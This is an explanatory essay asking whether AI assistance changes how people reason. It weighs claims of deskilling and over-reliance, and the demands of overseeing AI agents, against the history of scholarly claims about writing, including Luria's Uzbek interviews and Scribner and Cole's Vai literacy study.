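# Testing claims that AI assistance changes how people reason

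## What would it mean for AI to change how people reason?

AI assistance means using artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots and agents built on the same language models, for mental work that people would otherwise do themselves, such as drafting a text, solving a problem or writing a program. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the practice has since spread through schools, universities and offices, along with an argument about how it affects users. Some researchers hold that AI weakens human reasoning, and others that it strengthens it. Scholars once had a similar argument about writing, and they took decades to work out which of its claims they could test.

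Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put the case for erosion about as strongly as anyone has. They argue that long use of AI wears down the very abilities that people need in order to supervise it, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". For the opposite view one can turn to students. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey in the humanities and social sciences, nearly all respondents said that AI had made their learning more efficient, and many said it had improved their independent thinking. But roughly a quarter of the same students thought their critical thinking had declined, and nearly a fifth thought they had become less creative. (These are people's opinions of their own minds, and someone whose judgment has slipped may not be the best person to notice.)

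Both camps could be right, because "AI changes reasoning" covers at least five different claims.

### Five claims

One kind of claim is about how well people perform while using AI. They may do better or worse work than they would alone, but these results don't show what they could do without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to October 2026, cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

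A different claim is that people check the AI's answers less than they should. Researchers speak of over-reliance when someone accepts wrong AI output that they could have found to be wrong. Over-reliance concerns what people do, which can change while their abilities stay the same. A lawyer might accept an AI summary unchecked on Monday and go over the next one line by line on Tuesday because Tuesday's client is more important. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which a deliberately obstructive interface reduced over-reliance, although its users liked it less. That result would be odd if the users had lost the ability to judge.

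People may also try less hard, give up sooner or score lower on the next few problems just after they lose access to the AI. In one set of experiments in the same review, participants did worse after having an assistant for about ten minutes, which is too short a time to forget arithmetic. Riva and colleagues suggest that such drops may partly reflect motivation or the disruption of changed conditions.

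A lasting loss of skill is more serious. People may lose a skill they once had, which is called deskilling, or never acquire it, which is called never-skilling and is the worry about trainees. To show deskilling, a researcher needs to know how good people were before they used AI, while showing never-skilling requires a comparison with people who trained without it.

The broadest claim is that using AI changes how people reason across unrelated tasks, so that a student who drafts essays with a chatbot becomes worse (or better) at judging a medical risk. Psychologists call applying a skill to a new task "transfer", which is near if the new task resembles the old one and far if it does not. People who say that AI is making everyone stupid are usually claiming far transfer, which a drop in essay scores or a missed bug does not establish.

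Writers on the subject easily conflate these claims. Mitchell and colleagues combine over-reliance, fading vigilance, skill atrophy and weaker brain connectivity during essay writing into a single argument about degradation. All four effects may well be real. But lower brain activity is to be expected while an AI writes a person's essay, because the person is doing less of the work, and it doesn't show what that person can do the next day.

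All five involve cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or an AI. Offloading is not harmful in itself. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill, so the same act may be harmless for an expert and harmful for a beginner. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which is on the whole sceptical of alarm about AI, distinguishes earlier tools, which mostly stored and transmitted the products of thought, from AI agents, which offer a substitute for the inference itself. This distinction is not perfectly clean, since a calculator carries out the steps of a long division, but no earlier tool could draw conclusions for people on nearly any subject.

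### Effects with AI and effects after it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) drew the most useful distinction in this area in *Partners in Cognition*. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person is working with it, and effects *of* a technology show up later, when the person works without it. They mainly had in mind a benefit, a "cognitive residue" that good tools might leave behind, and they thought both kinds of effect depended on how mindfully the person took part. Tools do seem to differ in what they leave behind. *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) lists written language, maps and Arabic numerals among the tools that people can internalize, and adds that not every technology leaves its users more capable when they work without it.

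Applied to AI, the two terms become the effect with AI and the effect after AI. The effect after AI is how earlier AI use changes what a person later does without it, and it can be positive or negative. An invented example shows how to compute both effects. One group of students takes a test with AI, and another takes it without. Later, both groups take a test without AI.

| | First test | Later unaided test |
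|---|---|---|
| AI group | 90 (with AI) | 60 |
| Control group | 70 | 70 |
| Difference | +20 | −10 |

The effect with AI is 90 − 70 = +20, and the effect after AI is 60 − 70 = −10. The AI group's score falls by 30 points along the top row, but most of that fall comes from removing the help, so it doesn't measure the harm from using AI. If the group had scored 75 on the later test, its score would still have fallen by 15, but the effect after AI would have been +5.

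The −10 in the table is also consistent with three different effects. If both groups would have scored 70 before the study, the AI users lost 10 points of ability. If both would have scored 50, the AI users improved, but only half as much as the other group. And if both groups score 70 on a third test a month later, the AI users' lower score was temporary.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used the chatbot scored 89% on a coding assessment, significantly higher than students who didn't, but they retained less of the material afterwards.

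One objection to the second column is that it doesn't matter if the AI is always there. Perkins (1993) made a version of this objection in *Person-plus*, arguing that a student who keeps a well-organised notebook on the Norman Conquest has a fair claim to know what is in it. On this view, the unit that thinks and learns may be the person plus the notebook, and schools put too much effort into testing people without their tools. This seems right for a good deal of ordinary work, but less so when the job is to check the tool. Perkins made a similar point about decisions. People sensibly hand many of them over to instructions, contracts and laws, but they usually leave a person or a group, such as a jury, with the power to override them. That person or group needs some competence that does not come from the thing they may have to overrule.

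### What oversight asks of people

Oversight means people checking, correcting and stopping AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide it into monitoring and intervention. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for signs of trouble in a mass of output, most of which may be fine. (Psychologists can score this kind of task with d′, a measure that accounts for false alarms as well as hits.) The signs have to be visible, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation.

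Of the abilities involved, four are matters of reasoning that AI use might plausibly change:

- spotting an error, such as a wrong figure in an otherwise fluent page
- following an argument or a piece of code closely enough to see whether each step supports the next
- judging one's own confidence, so as to know when to look again or call for help
- persisting with checking that is slow and hard

The ability to check an AI's work and the willingness to do so can fail separately. An experienced programmer may be able to follow the code but stop checking it, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue" in people who must keep clicking to let an agent continue. Not every missed error points to a change in the person. Gaube and colleagues note that people have always been bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and a poor display can completely hide the sign of an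 error.

The question is pressing because AI systems now do so much work unsupervised. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that year. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. So agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled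 person a day or more, but at the 50% horizon they also fail half the time, and someone has to identify the failures.

Unlike most jobs, METR's standard tasks come with automatic scoring. Work whose success depends on judgment still needs a human to assess it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update found models weaker at such work, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful.

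People have already begun to spend their working time differently. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, and among those who answered both times, work had shifted moderately from creating towards verifying. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. Their findings rely on engineers' impressions rather than time logs, and predate agents that can work through a day-long task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which knowledge workers described the same shift, from "doing" to "overseeing".

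In formal mathematics, machines have taken over much of the checking. Lean is a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. In a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, each conjecture is written as a Lean statement, and the model must prove either it or its negation. Once Lean accepts the proof, no human has to go through the steps, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant. The GitHub user igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, ran an automated prover called Aristotle on 823 textbook problems. It produced verified proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. In the rest, it had correctly proved a different theorem. The formal statements that models are given to prove can also be wrong. Members of the Lean community (2025) shared a paper reporting that an existing Lean version of one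 of Paul Erdős's problems was "in fact incorrect for a subtle reason". Reading a short formal statement is far less work than refereeing a long proof, but it takes someone who understands the question.

### Terms for weighing the evidence

Suppose the students in the invented example had chosen whether to use AI. The −10 would then mean very little, since those who chose AI might have been weaker, busier or less interested to begin with. This problem is called selection, and it occurs when the way people join or stay in a group distorts the comparison. Vella and Blincoe's second round left out four respondents who were not using AI assistants. That is too few to matter much, but a study that lost all its disappointed users would make the tool look better than it is.

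Riva and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores. AI use may have lowered the scores, people who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more, or a third factor, such as age, may confound the comparison by affecting both AI use and scores. Randomly assigning who gets the AI addresses this problem, because the groups then differ at the start only by chance.

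Researchers can compare results from different tests using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 20 points, a difference of −10 is a d of −0.5. Riva and colleagues report an experiment in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those who had used AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was d = 0.74 in size, which implies a standard deviation of about 23 points.

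Finally, a confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. An estimated effect of −10 is decent evidence of harm if its interval runs from −18 to −2, but it is compatible with a modest benefit if the interval runs from −25 to +5. Intervals can be very wide. The interval for the 12-hour time horizon that Cotra discusses ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

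### Why writing is a useful precedent

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and make them seem wise when they aren't. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* treats this as the first in a long run of false alarms, and argues that this record should make people slower to believe new alarms, including those about AI. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show which particular skills are safe. In the twentieth century, scholars reversed the fear and proposed what is now called the literacy thesis, that writing gives people general powers of abstract and logical thought that oral cultures lack. This claim of far transfer was severely confounded, because nearly everyone who could read had also been to school. Researchers made progress when they studied people who could read but hadn't been to school, and tested particular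 skills instead of "thought" in general.

AI is spreading faster than writing did. Writing spread over millennia, so even in the twentieth century researchers could find readers and non-readers living in the same villages. ChatGPT is four years old. Researchers can still assign AI at random and test the same people before and after, which nobody could do when writing was new. But adults who have never worked with AI will soon be scarce in some occupations, and researchers can't go back to measure a baseline they missed.

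## What did scholars claim that writing did to the mind, and on what evidence?

Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914) presents the complaint about writing through an Egyptian story. The god Theuth offers King Thamus his invention, letters, as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the right person to judge its usefulness, and he predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories.

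Goody and Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, point to another objection in the dialogue, that nobody can question a written text, because its words stay the same whatever a reader asks. Thamus's prediction about memory is a claim about deskilling, while the warning that readers will only seem wise is about how well people judge their own understanding. Plato tested neither claim, and he made his objections in writing. Some of his arguments are so long that Goody and Watt doubt anyone could have composed or fully followed them in speech alone.

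By the 1960s the literacy thesis had become the dominant view. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, report that in 1965 the head of UNESCO called for faster literacy programmes, arguing that deep psychological differences separated oral from literate thinking. The belief had practical consequences, since an official who thinks people need writing to think abstractly may also conclude that villagers who can't read are unfit to take part in a modern society.

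Earlier writers had attributed the difference to the people themselves. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, in *The Making of Mind*, recalls that Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had called the thought of nonliterate peoples "prelogical", while the English ethnographer W. H. R. Rivers held that they reasoned by the same laws as everyone else but sorted the world into different categories. Both sides relied mostly on anecdotes from explorers and missionaries. The literacy thesis improved on these views in one respect, because it traced the supposed difference to a tool anyone could learn to use.

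### What writing was supposed to do

In *Preface to Plato* (1963), the classicist Eric Havelock argued that before writing, the Greeks stored their customs and practical knowledge in verse, which they remembered by identifying emotionally with its heroes. The *Iliad*, for example, gives the procedure for launching a ship as a set of orders within the story. In Havelock's account, writing made this memorization unnecessary. A passage in *I.A. Richards on Eric Havelock* (McLuhan's New Sciences) describes the mechanism: readers could look at the words again and ask what they meant, which would have spoiled a performance. Havelock called the result the separation of the knower from the known. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence consisted of texts, so he had to infer how people thought before writing from poems that someone had written down.

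**Goody and Watt on history and logic.** The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt began with how oral societies treat the past. The Tiv of Nigeria used long genealogies to argue over rights and duties in court. British officials wrote these genealogies down. Forty years later, their successors were still consulting the written versions, which the Tiv insisted were wrong. Neither side realised that the Tiv had been adjusting the genealogies to fit the groups that existed at the time. Similarly, around 1900, people in Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, said that its founder had had seven sons, one for each division that could supply the ruler. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later people said that he had had five sons.

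Writing interferes with this kind of quiet revision. Goody and Watt argue that once the Greeks had Homer and Hesiod in writing, they could see that the old stories contradicted each other and no longer fitted what people believed. Hecataeus called many of the stories ridiculous, and Thucydides later tried to exclude whatever he could not verify. On this account, that is how the Greeks came to separate history from myth. Goody and Watt also argue that logic developed because written words were independent of any particular conversation, which let people ask what "justice" meant in general. They add that the Greeks used one word for both "element" and "letter of the alphabet", and that Aristotle used letters to stand for the terms of a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises.

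The Tiv and Gonja cases are good evidence that people who have no fixed record of the past can't easily notice when their story of it has changed. But they don't show that a Tiv elder would miss a contradiction between two statements made in front of him. Goody and Watt were more careful on this point than many of the people who cited them. They rejected the idea that literate and nonliterate peoples have radically different mental attributes, and they doubted that anyone could ever fully establish how far the alphabet had caused the Greek innovations. Greece was a single case, and it was also a rich urban society.

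The psychologists Patricia Greenfield and Jerome Bruner, in *Culture and Cognitive Growth* (1966), applied the idea to how individual children develop. Speakers can rely on the situation around them to make their meaning clear, but writers have to do it with words alone. Greenfield reasoned that speech tied to its context goes with thought tied to its context, and that written language therefore gives people the means for abstract thought. Bruner generalised this to all the technologies of a culture. Scribner and Cole quote the claim that societies with a written language "push cognitive growth better, earlier and longer than others". The step from speech to thought is the weakest part of the argument, because a person who points and says "that one" may have a general idea in mind.

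**Olson on meaning in the text.** In *From Utterance to Text* (1977), the psychologist David Olson claimed that literate people come to treat meaning as lying in the text itself, whatever the writer or speaker intended. They can then infer from wording alone that John did the hitting, whether the sentence is "John hit Mary" or "Mary was hit by John". They can also draw conclusions from a statement regardless of whether it is true. Olson credited the alphabet and the printing press with making language more explicit. His experiments compared children too young for school with schoolchildren and literate adults, so the readers were also older than the non-readers.

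In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, made the broadest claim, that writing restructures thought itself. He argued that people in a culture without writing lose a complicated line of thought unless they can recall it, so they think in forms that are easy to remember, such as proverbs, stock phrases and stories of conflict. In his account, a text keeps the thought outside the head, which frees people to analyse it and try out new ideas.

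Ong listed nine features of oral thought and expression, including a tendency to join statements with "and" rather than subordinate one to another. He illustrated this with two translations of the opening of Genesis. The Douay translation of 1610, which stays close to the additive Hebrew, has nine introductory "ands", while an American translation of 1970 has two. The translations differ in prose style, but that doesn't necessarily mean their translators thought differently. For evidence about reasoning, Ong relied heavily on Luria's interviews in Soviet Central Asia.

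### Luria's interviews in Uzbekistan

Luria made two expeditions in 1931 and 1932, mainly to Uzbekistan, to see how social change altered people's thinking. The government was then pushing peasants into collective farms. Luria's colleague Lev Vygotsky helped plan the work but was too ill with tuberculosis to travel. Michael Cole (1976) writes in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's book that critics in Moscow complained that the results could be taken as an insult to the people Luria had studied. The book did not come out in Russian until 1974.

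Luria and his colleagues interviewed people informally, in long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, often in groups. They gradually introduced tasks that resembled local riddles. Interviewers argued with people's answers, often by quoting an imaginary person who had answered differently. Women interviewed the women, because men could not enter their quarters.

In one task, the interviewer showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which belonged together. An educated person would normally leave out the log, because the other three are tools. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who could not read, kept all four. He explained that they were all needed, since sawing takes a saw and splitting takes a hatchet. When the interviewer told him that another man had left out the log, Rakmat supposed that the man had plenty of firewood. The interviewer then pointed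 out that the other three were tools, and Rakmat replied, "Yes, but even if we have tools, we still need wood."

Rakmat clearly understood that the word "tool" did not determine which things were useful together. He was answering a practical question instead of the one the interviewer had in mind. People with only a year or two of schooling usually sorted by category. When they saw a glass, a saucepan, a pair of spectacles and a bottle, they put aside the saucepan because it was metal and the others were glass.

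Luria also posed syllogisms. In the best-known one, the premises are that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that the island of Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and the question is what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager answered that there were different sorts of bears. Pressed again, he said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that "we always speak only of what we see". He would accept the word of an old man who had seen a white bear, but could not say himself because he had not seen one. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears were white.

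Luria's less educated subjects handled a syllogism about cotton slightly better because they knew the crop. When they were told that cotton needs heat and dryness and that England is cold and damp, some at first refused to say whether cotton would grow there. After they had discussed it at length and been asked to go only by what the words suggested, they reluctantly concluded that it would not.

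Luria wrote that these people judged practical matters very well and could draw the conclusions that followed. But he thought they had not acquired the syllogism as a device, because they distrusted premises from outside their experience and did not treat them as universal. They often failed to hear the sentences as parts of one problem. When asked to repeat a syllogism about gold and rust, some turned the premises into questions or dropped the link between them. Distrust explains these garbled repetitions less well than it explains the answer about the bears, since a person can repeat a premise without believing it.

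### Greenfield's sorting task in Senegal

Greenfield worked with Wolof children in Senegal, some of whom went to school and some of whom did not. She gave them pictures or objects to sort into groups of things that belonged together, and then asked them to explain their groups. The children could sort the same set completely by colour, by form or by function. Scribner and Cole describe three measures that she took as signs of abstract thinking:

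- whether a child changed the basis of sorting from one trial to the next, for example from colour to function
- whether the child explained a group in a full sentence, such as "these are red", or only with a label or phrase, such as "red"
- whether the child could say why he or she thought the items were alike

The schoolchildren did better on all three, and Greenfield inferred that they had a general capacity for abstract thought that the other children lacked. But some of these measures are much better evidence of abstraction than others. A child who sorts by colour and later by function has at least shown that he can look at the same objects in two ways. It is less clear that a child who says "these are red" is thinking more abstractly than one who says "red". Both have picked out the same property, and the first may simply have learned to answer a teacher in sentences.

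### Why the studies could not decide the matter

The trouble with the Uzbek evidence is visible in the five groups that Luria compared.

| Group | Reading and education | Work and public life |
|---|---|---|
| Women in remote villages | Could not read | Took no part in modern public life |
| Peasants in remote villages | Could not read | Farmed for themselves |
| Women on short courses for kindergarten teachers | Mostly no formal schooling, almost no literacy training | Preparing for a new occupation |
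| Collective-farm activists and young people | Brief schooling or short courses; many barely literate | Ran farms and work brigades |
| Women at a teachers' school | Two or three years of study | Preparing to teach |

Reading, schooling and new kinds of work increase together down the table, so their effects are confounded. A farm chairman had to plan production, divide up labour and deal with people from outside the village, and any of this might have taught him to reason from facts he had not observed himself. Luria did not divide his groups by literacy. He expected the kindergarten trainees to show the new ways of thinking, although most had barely begun to read, because he attributed the change to their part in the new society. Ong nevertheless held that the findings clearly reflected the difference between orality and literacy, and he treated most of the rest as Marxist framing. The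 study's design gives no reason to prefer his explanation to Luria's.

Greenfield's comparison had a similar flaw. The children who could read were those who went to school, where, as Scribner and Cole point out, pupils learn much besides reading. In particular, they get constant practice in treating one problem as an example of a general type. Selection may also affect such comparisons. Cole, Sharp and Lave, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Education*, warn that family income and home language can affect how long a child stays at school, so some of the differences may have existed before the children started.

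The tasks resembled schoolwork. Outside a classroom, few people ask you to group similar things for no purpose, or to answer a question about bears when they have just told you the answer. In Yucatán, Cole and colleagues asked Mayan farmers to group kernels of maize by features the farmers readily used to describe them, and the farmers did no better than with geometric figures. The difficulty therefore seems to have come from the request rather than from unfamiliar objects. The researchers wondered whether such tasks mattered much outside experiments and possibly schools.

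Sylvia Scribner, an American psychologist, made the most telling objection to the syllogism evidence. In *Modes of thinking and ways of speaking* (1977), she looked at the reasons people gave as well as whether their answers were right. In one problem, people were told that everyone who owns a house pays a house tax and that a certain man does not pay it, then asked whether he owns a house. Some justified their answers from the premises alone, which Scribner called a theoretical approach. Others showed what she called an empiric bias, bringing in facts of their own, such as whether the man had the money to pay. Schooled adults in Africa tended to take the theoretical approach, while unschooled adults tended to show the empiric bias.

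An empirical answer can be logical. The villager who would not name the colour of the bears reasoned that people cannot speak about things they have not seen, and that he had not seen the bears, so he could not speak about them. This is a valid syllogism, although he had refused the interviewer's premise and started from a different one. On Scribner's analysis, schooling teaches that a logic problem is a special genre of talk, a little like a riddle, in which people accept the opening statements and leave out everything else they know. The people who eventually agreed that cotton would not grow in England did this after the interviewer had explained what he wanted.

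Ong anticipated part of the objection. He granted that Luria's subjects were not used to such questions, but replied that this was his point, since an oral culture does not deal in such things. This reply seems to me to concede more than he intended.

If the answers differed because the questions were unfamiliar, practice with such questions would be enough to explain the results, without any restructuring of thought.

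Luria and Greenfield also interpreted their results through theories of child development. Vygotsky had found that older preschoolers and young schoolchildren group objects by their place in a situation, and that adolescents group them by category. By that standard, the thinking of a man who kept the log with the saw seemed to have stopped developing. Cole doubted that these theories could be applied across cultures in this way. He suspected that Luria's subjects had applied modes of thought they already had to a new kind of problem, rather than acquiring new ones. Scribner and Cole also objected to inferring what literacy does for one person now from what it did over centuries. Even if Greek logic did depend on the alphabet, it wouldn't follow that a Senegalese child who learns to read will go through the same change in a few years.

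### Objections from the field, and the best case for the thesis

Some anthropologists thought that the thesis misdescribed oral societies. Ruth Finnegan, who had recorded stories among the Limba of Sierra Leone, argued against the idea of a "great divide" in *Literacy versus Non-literacy* (1973). She argued that people without writing also stand back from their experience and comment on it, often through stories and songs. If she was right, detachment does not depend on having a text to look at. Ong objected to her phrase "oral literature", which he compared to calling a horse an automobile without wheels. His objection to the term is fair, but it does not address her argument about detachment.

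Brian Street argued in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) that literacy has no fixed effects of its own. He called the opposing view the "autonomous" model, because its supporters treat reading and writing as a neutral technique with the same effects everywhere. In Iranian villages in the 1970s, Street found men who had learned to read in Quranic schools and had adapted the skill to keeping accounts in the fruit trade. What they gained from literacy depended on what they used it for. Street's argument makes a single overall effect of literacy unlikely, but a particular use, such as comparing two written accounts of the same event, may still have similar effects wherever people practise it.

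Scribner herself had once made a good case for the thesis. In a 1968 essay, which the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1992) published, she pointed out that several peoples had invented writing independently, and that large changes in government, trade and technology had regularly accompanied it. She also noted that writing is more than recorded speech. Mathematicians and logicians have created written languages with no counterpart in conversation, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing much algebra without them. But she acknowledged that no experiment yet supported her hypotheses directly. A few years later she and Cole went to Liberia to test them among the Vai, some of whom had learned to read without going to school.

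New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy* presents Goody's later version of the argument, which is that people can step back from a text, examine it and criticise it because it stays fixed, while this is difficult to do with speech as it goes by. This is probably the strongest part of the case, but it mostly concerns what people can do while they have writing in front of them, which is the effect *with* a technology. For example, a historian needs to have two chronicles at hand to compare them. Whether years of such work would make the same historian better at judging a spoken argument is a question about transfer, which we can't answer from the Greek evidence.

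In *Towards a psychology of literacy*, Olson (1996) moved towards a narrower claim, that writing gives people a model for thinking about speech. This model includes the idea that speech consists of sentences, words and phonemes (the separate sounds that distinguish one word from another). The claim is easier to test than one about logic in general, because researchers can ask readers and non-readers to divide the same spoken sentence into parts.

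### The return of orality

Commentators revived the thesis in 2025 and 2026 as a warning. Megan Marz collects several examples in *The Return to Orality*. The journalist Derek Thompson laments a "handoff from a culture of literacy to a culture of orality" and fears losing the capacity for abstract thought that made science and philosophy possible. Joe Weisenthal of Bloomberg expects the change to "fundamentally rewire the logic engine of the human brain". James Marriott of the London *Times* doubts that an advanced civilisation can run on the intellectual equipment of a preliterate society. All three use Ong's work to argue that digital media are undoing writing's effects on the mind.

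Marz replies that they have misread Ong, who used "primary orality" only for cultures with no knowledge of writing. Ong used "secondary orality" for radio, telephone and television, because these media depend on writing and print, as when a broadcaster reads from a script. In a 1996 interview he said that online text is not directly oral, because it reaches people through the eye, and he suggested calling it "secondary literacy". Marz adds that the videos that supposedly make people oral again are full of text, and that office workers now spend much of their day writing.

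Marz is right about Ong, whose definitions rule out a simple return to a time before writing. But people who watch more and read less might still become worse at following a long argument. Luria's findings can't tell us whether they do, because his villagers had never learned to read, whereas the people Thompson and Marriott worry about learned as children and may be losing the habit. To find out, someone would have to test the same readers before and after their habits changed.

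## How did the Vai study separate literacy from schooling?

To separate the effects of reading from the effects of school, Scribner and Cole needed adults who could read but had never attended school, living alongside people who couldn't read. During earlier research in Liberia, they had heard of a people who might fit. In January 1973 they made a short trip to Grand Cape Mount County, in north-west Liberia, where they met rice farmers and craftsmen who read and wrote the Vai people's own script. The preface to Smith's *An Ethnography of Literacy in a Vai Town* (1978), the project's first working paper, describes the visit.

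### Three scripts in one society

The Vai had invented their script about 150 years before the study. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes it as a syllabary, in which each character stands for a syllable rather than a single sound. It has about 200 characters, with a common core of 20 to 40.

Michael Smith, an anthropologist from Cambridge, found 18 people in one Vai town who knew the script. Most had started in their late teens or early twenties, and people usually took one to three months to learn. They learned from whoever was around. One man worked at a sawmill with a fellow sawyer who kept getting letters and answering them, so he asked the sawyer to teach him. Their sessions sometimes lasted five minutes. Another had an uncle who wanted help with a carpentry business and kept all its papers in Vai script. The uncle wrote out a long story, and when his nephew could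 read it, he knew the script. There were no examinations, but twelve of the 18 said that a pupil had finished when he could read, write and answer letters without mistakes.

Arabic was taught at Qur'anic schools. Parents usually sent their sons between the ages of 7 and 11, whether the boys wanted to go or not, and several men told Smith that they had run away. The boys memorised verses from wooden boards for hours a day. According to Scribner and Cole, most never understood the language, and as adults could only read or write out passages and prayers they already knew. A few went on to study Islamic law and commentary. English was taught at government and mission schools, mostly outside Vai country, and villagers saw little of it except in the papers of chiefs' clerks.

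This gave the researchers four groups to compare. The shares of men in each literate group come from *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of the project by LCHC, the laboratory where Scribner and Cole worked.

| Group | Share of men | How they learned | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vai script readers | about 20% | At home or at work, from a relative or friend | Letters, lists and accounts |
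| Arabic readers | about 16% | Qur'anic school, often for years | Reciting the Qur'an, prayer |
| English readers | about 6% | Government or mission school | Official business, letters |
| Nonliterate people | about 70% | – | Sent and received letters through scribes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some men read two or all three scripts. About a fifth of literate men read both Vai and Arabic.

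Learning the Vai script changed very little else in a person's life. It did not lead to a profession or require people to master knowledge they couldn't get by word of mouth. Readers and nonreaders grew rice in the same villages, and nearly all were Muslims. Any difference in how they reasoned would therefore be hard to attribute to schooling.

The separation was not perfect, though. According to the publisher's summary of *The Psychology of Literacy*, Scribner and Cole's 1981 book on the whole project, about half of Vai readers had no formal schooling. For the rest, the researchers had to separate the effects of literacy and schooling statistically.

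### The survey: did the script substitute for school?

The team first asked whether Vai literacy improved performance on the same tests as schooling did. They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. Some were tests on which schooled Liberians had done better in earlier research. Others were sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those Greenfield and Olson had used to support their theories about writing.

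Scribner and Cole analysed the scores by regression, a method that estimates how scores differ with one characteristic among people who are alike on the others. A simplified version of the equation looks like this:

score = a + b × (years of schooling) + c × (reads Vai script) + other terms

"Reads Vai script" is 1 for a reader and 0 for a nonreader. The number b is the expected gain from one more year of school for people who are equally literate, and c is the expected gap between readers and nonreaders with the same amount of schooling. If the literacy thesis is right, c should be clearly above zero on tests of abstract thought.

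In the Vai study, scores rose with years of schooling, as they had in earlier studies, but readers of the Vai script did not differ significantly from nonreaders on any measure, meaning that any gap between them would turn up at least one time in twenty if there were no real difference. Arabic literacy did not substitute for school either. According to LCHC, school made the most difference when the testers asked people to explain their answers, which fits what Greenfield found in Senegal.

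A small difference can exist without being statistically significant, and neither of Scribner and Cole's 1978 articles gives confidence intervals for these comparisons. But the tests detected an effect of schooling, even though far fewer men read English than Vai. They would probably also have detected an effect of the Vai script if it were anywhere near as large.

One result bears on Luria's Uzbek peasants, who had grouped the log with the saw. The 1981 book, quoted in Spinuzzi (2018), *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, reports which Vai adults sorted things by category, and "the only factor consistently associated with taxonomic choices was urban living". Luria could not have separated the influence of urban living from the others. The reason for the association is less clear. People in a city may see goods laid out by type more often than farmers do, or people who already think in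 categories may be more likely to move there.

### Tests of knowledge about language

The researchers then tried a narrower idea. Perhaps people who learn to write come to see language itself as something they can examine. Psychologists call this metalinguistic knowledge, and Goody among others had expected writing to produce it. The team tested it in several ways:

- whether people could keep a thing and its name apart
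- whether they could define words
- whether they could recognise an ungrammatical sentence in spoken Vai and say what was wrong with it
- whether they could solve a syllogism

Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks and no better on others. Scores on the different tasks were also almost completely uncorrelated, which did more damage to the idea. If a single awareness of language lay behind all the tasks, people who were good at defining words should also have tended to be good at spotting bad grammar. They didn't, so there was no reason to think the tasks measured one thing.

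The exception was the grammar task, where readers of the script were consistently better at explaining what was wrong with a faulty sentence. To explain this, the researchers recalled that Vai readers often argued over whether a phrase in a letter was "proper" Vai. Smith's interviews fit this explanation. Two of the 18 readers told him you could recognise someone learned in the script by the way he spoke, because he kept English words out of his Vai. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result, and almost any isolated finding can be explained that way.

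By the end of the first year of fieldwork, Scribner and Cole felt they had made little progress. They had been giving Vai adults tests taken from theories of child development. They decided instead to find out what people did with the script, work out which skills this required, and build tests of those skills.

### What people used the script for

People who knew the Vai script used it mostly to write letters. Taxis arriving in a village often brought some, and readers of the script sent and received between one and forty a month. The Vai also had a good system for passing on news by word of mouth. When Scribner and Cole asked why they wrote letters, people usually answered that a letter would stay secret and was sure to arrive.

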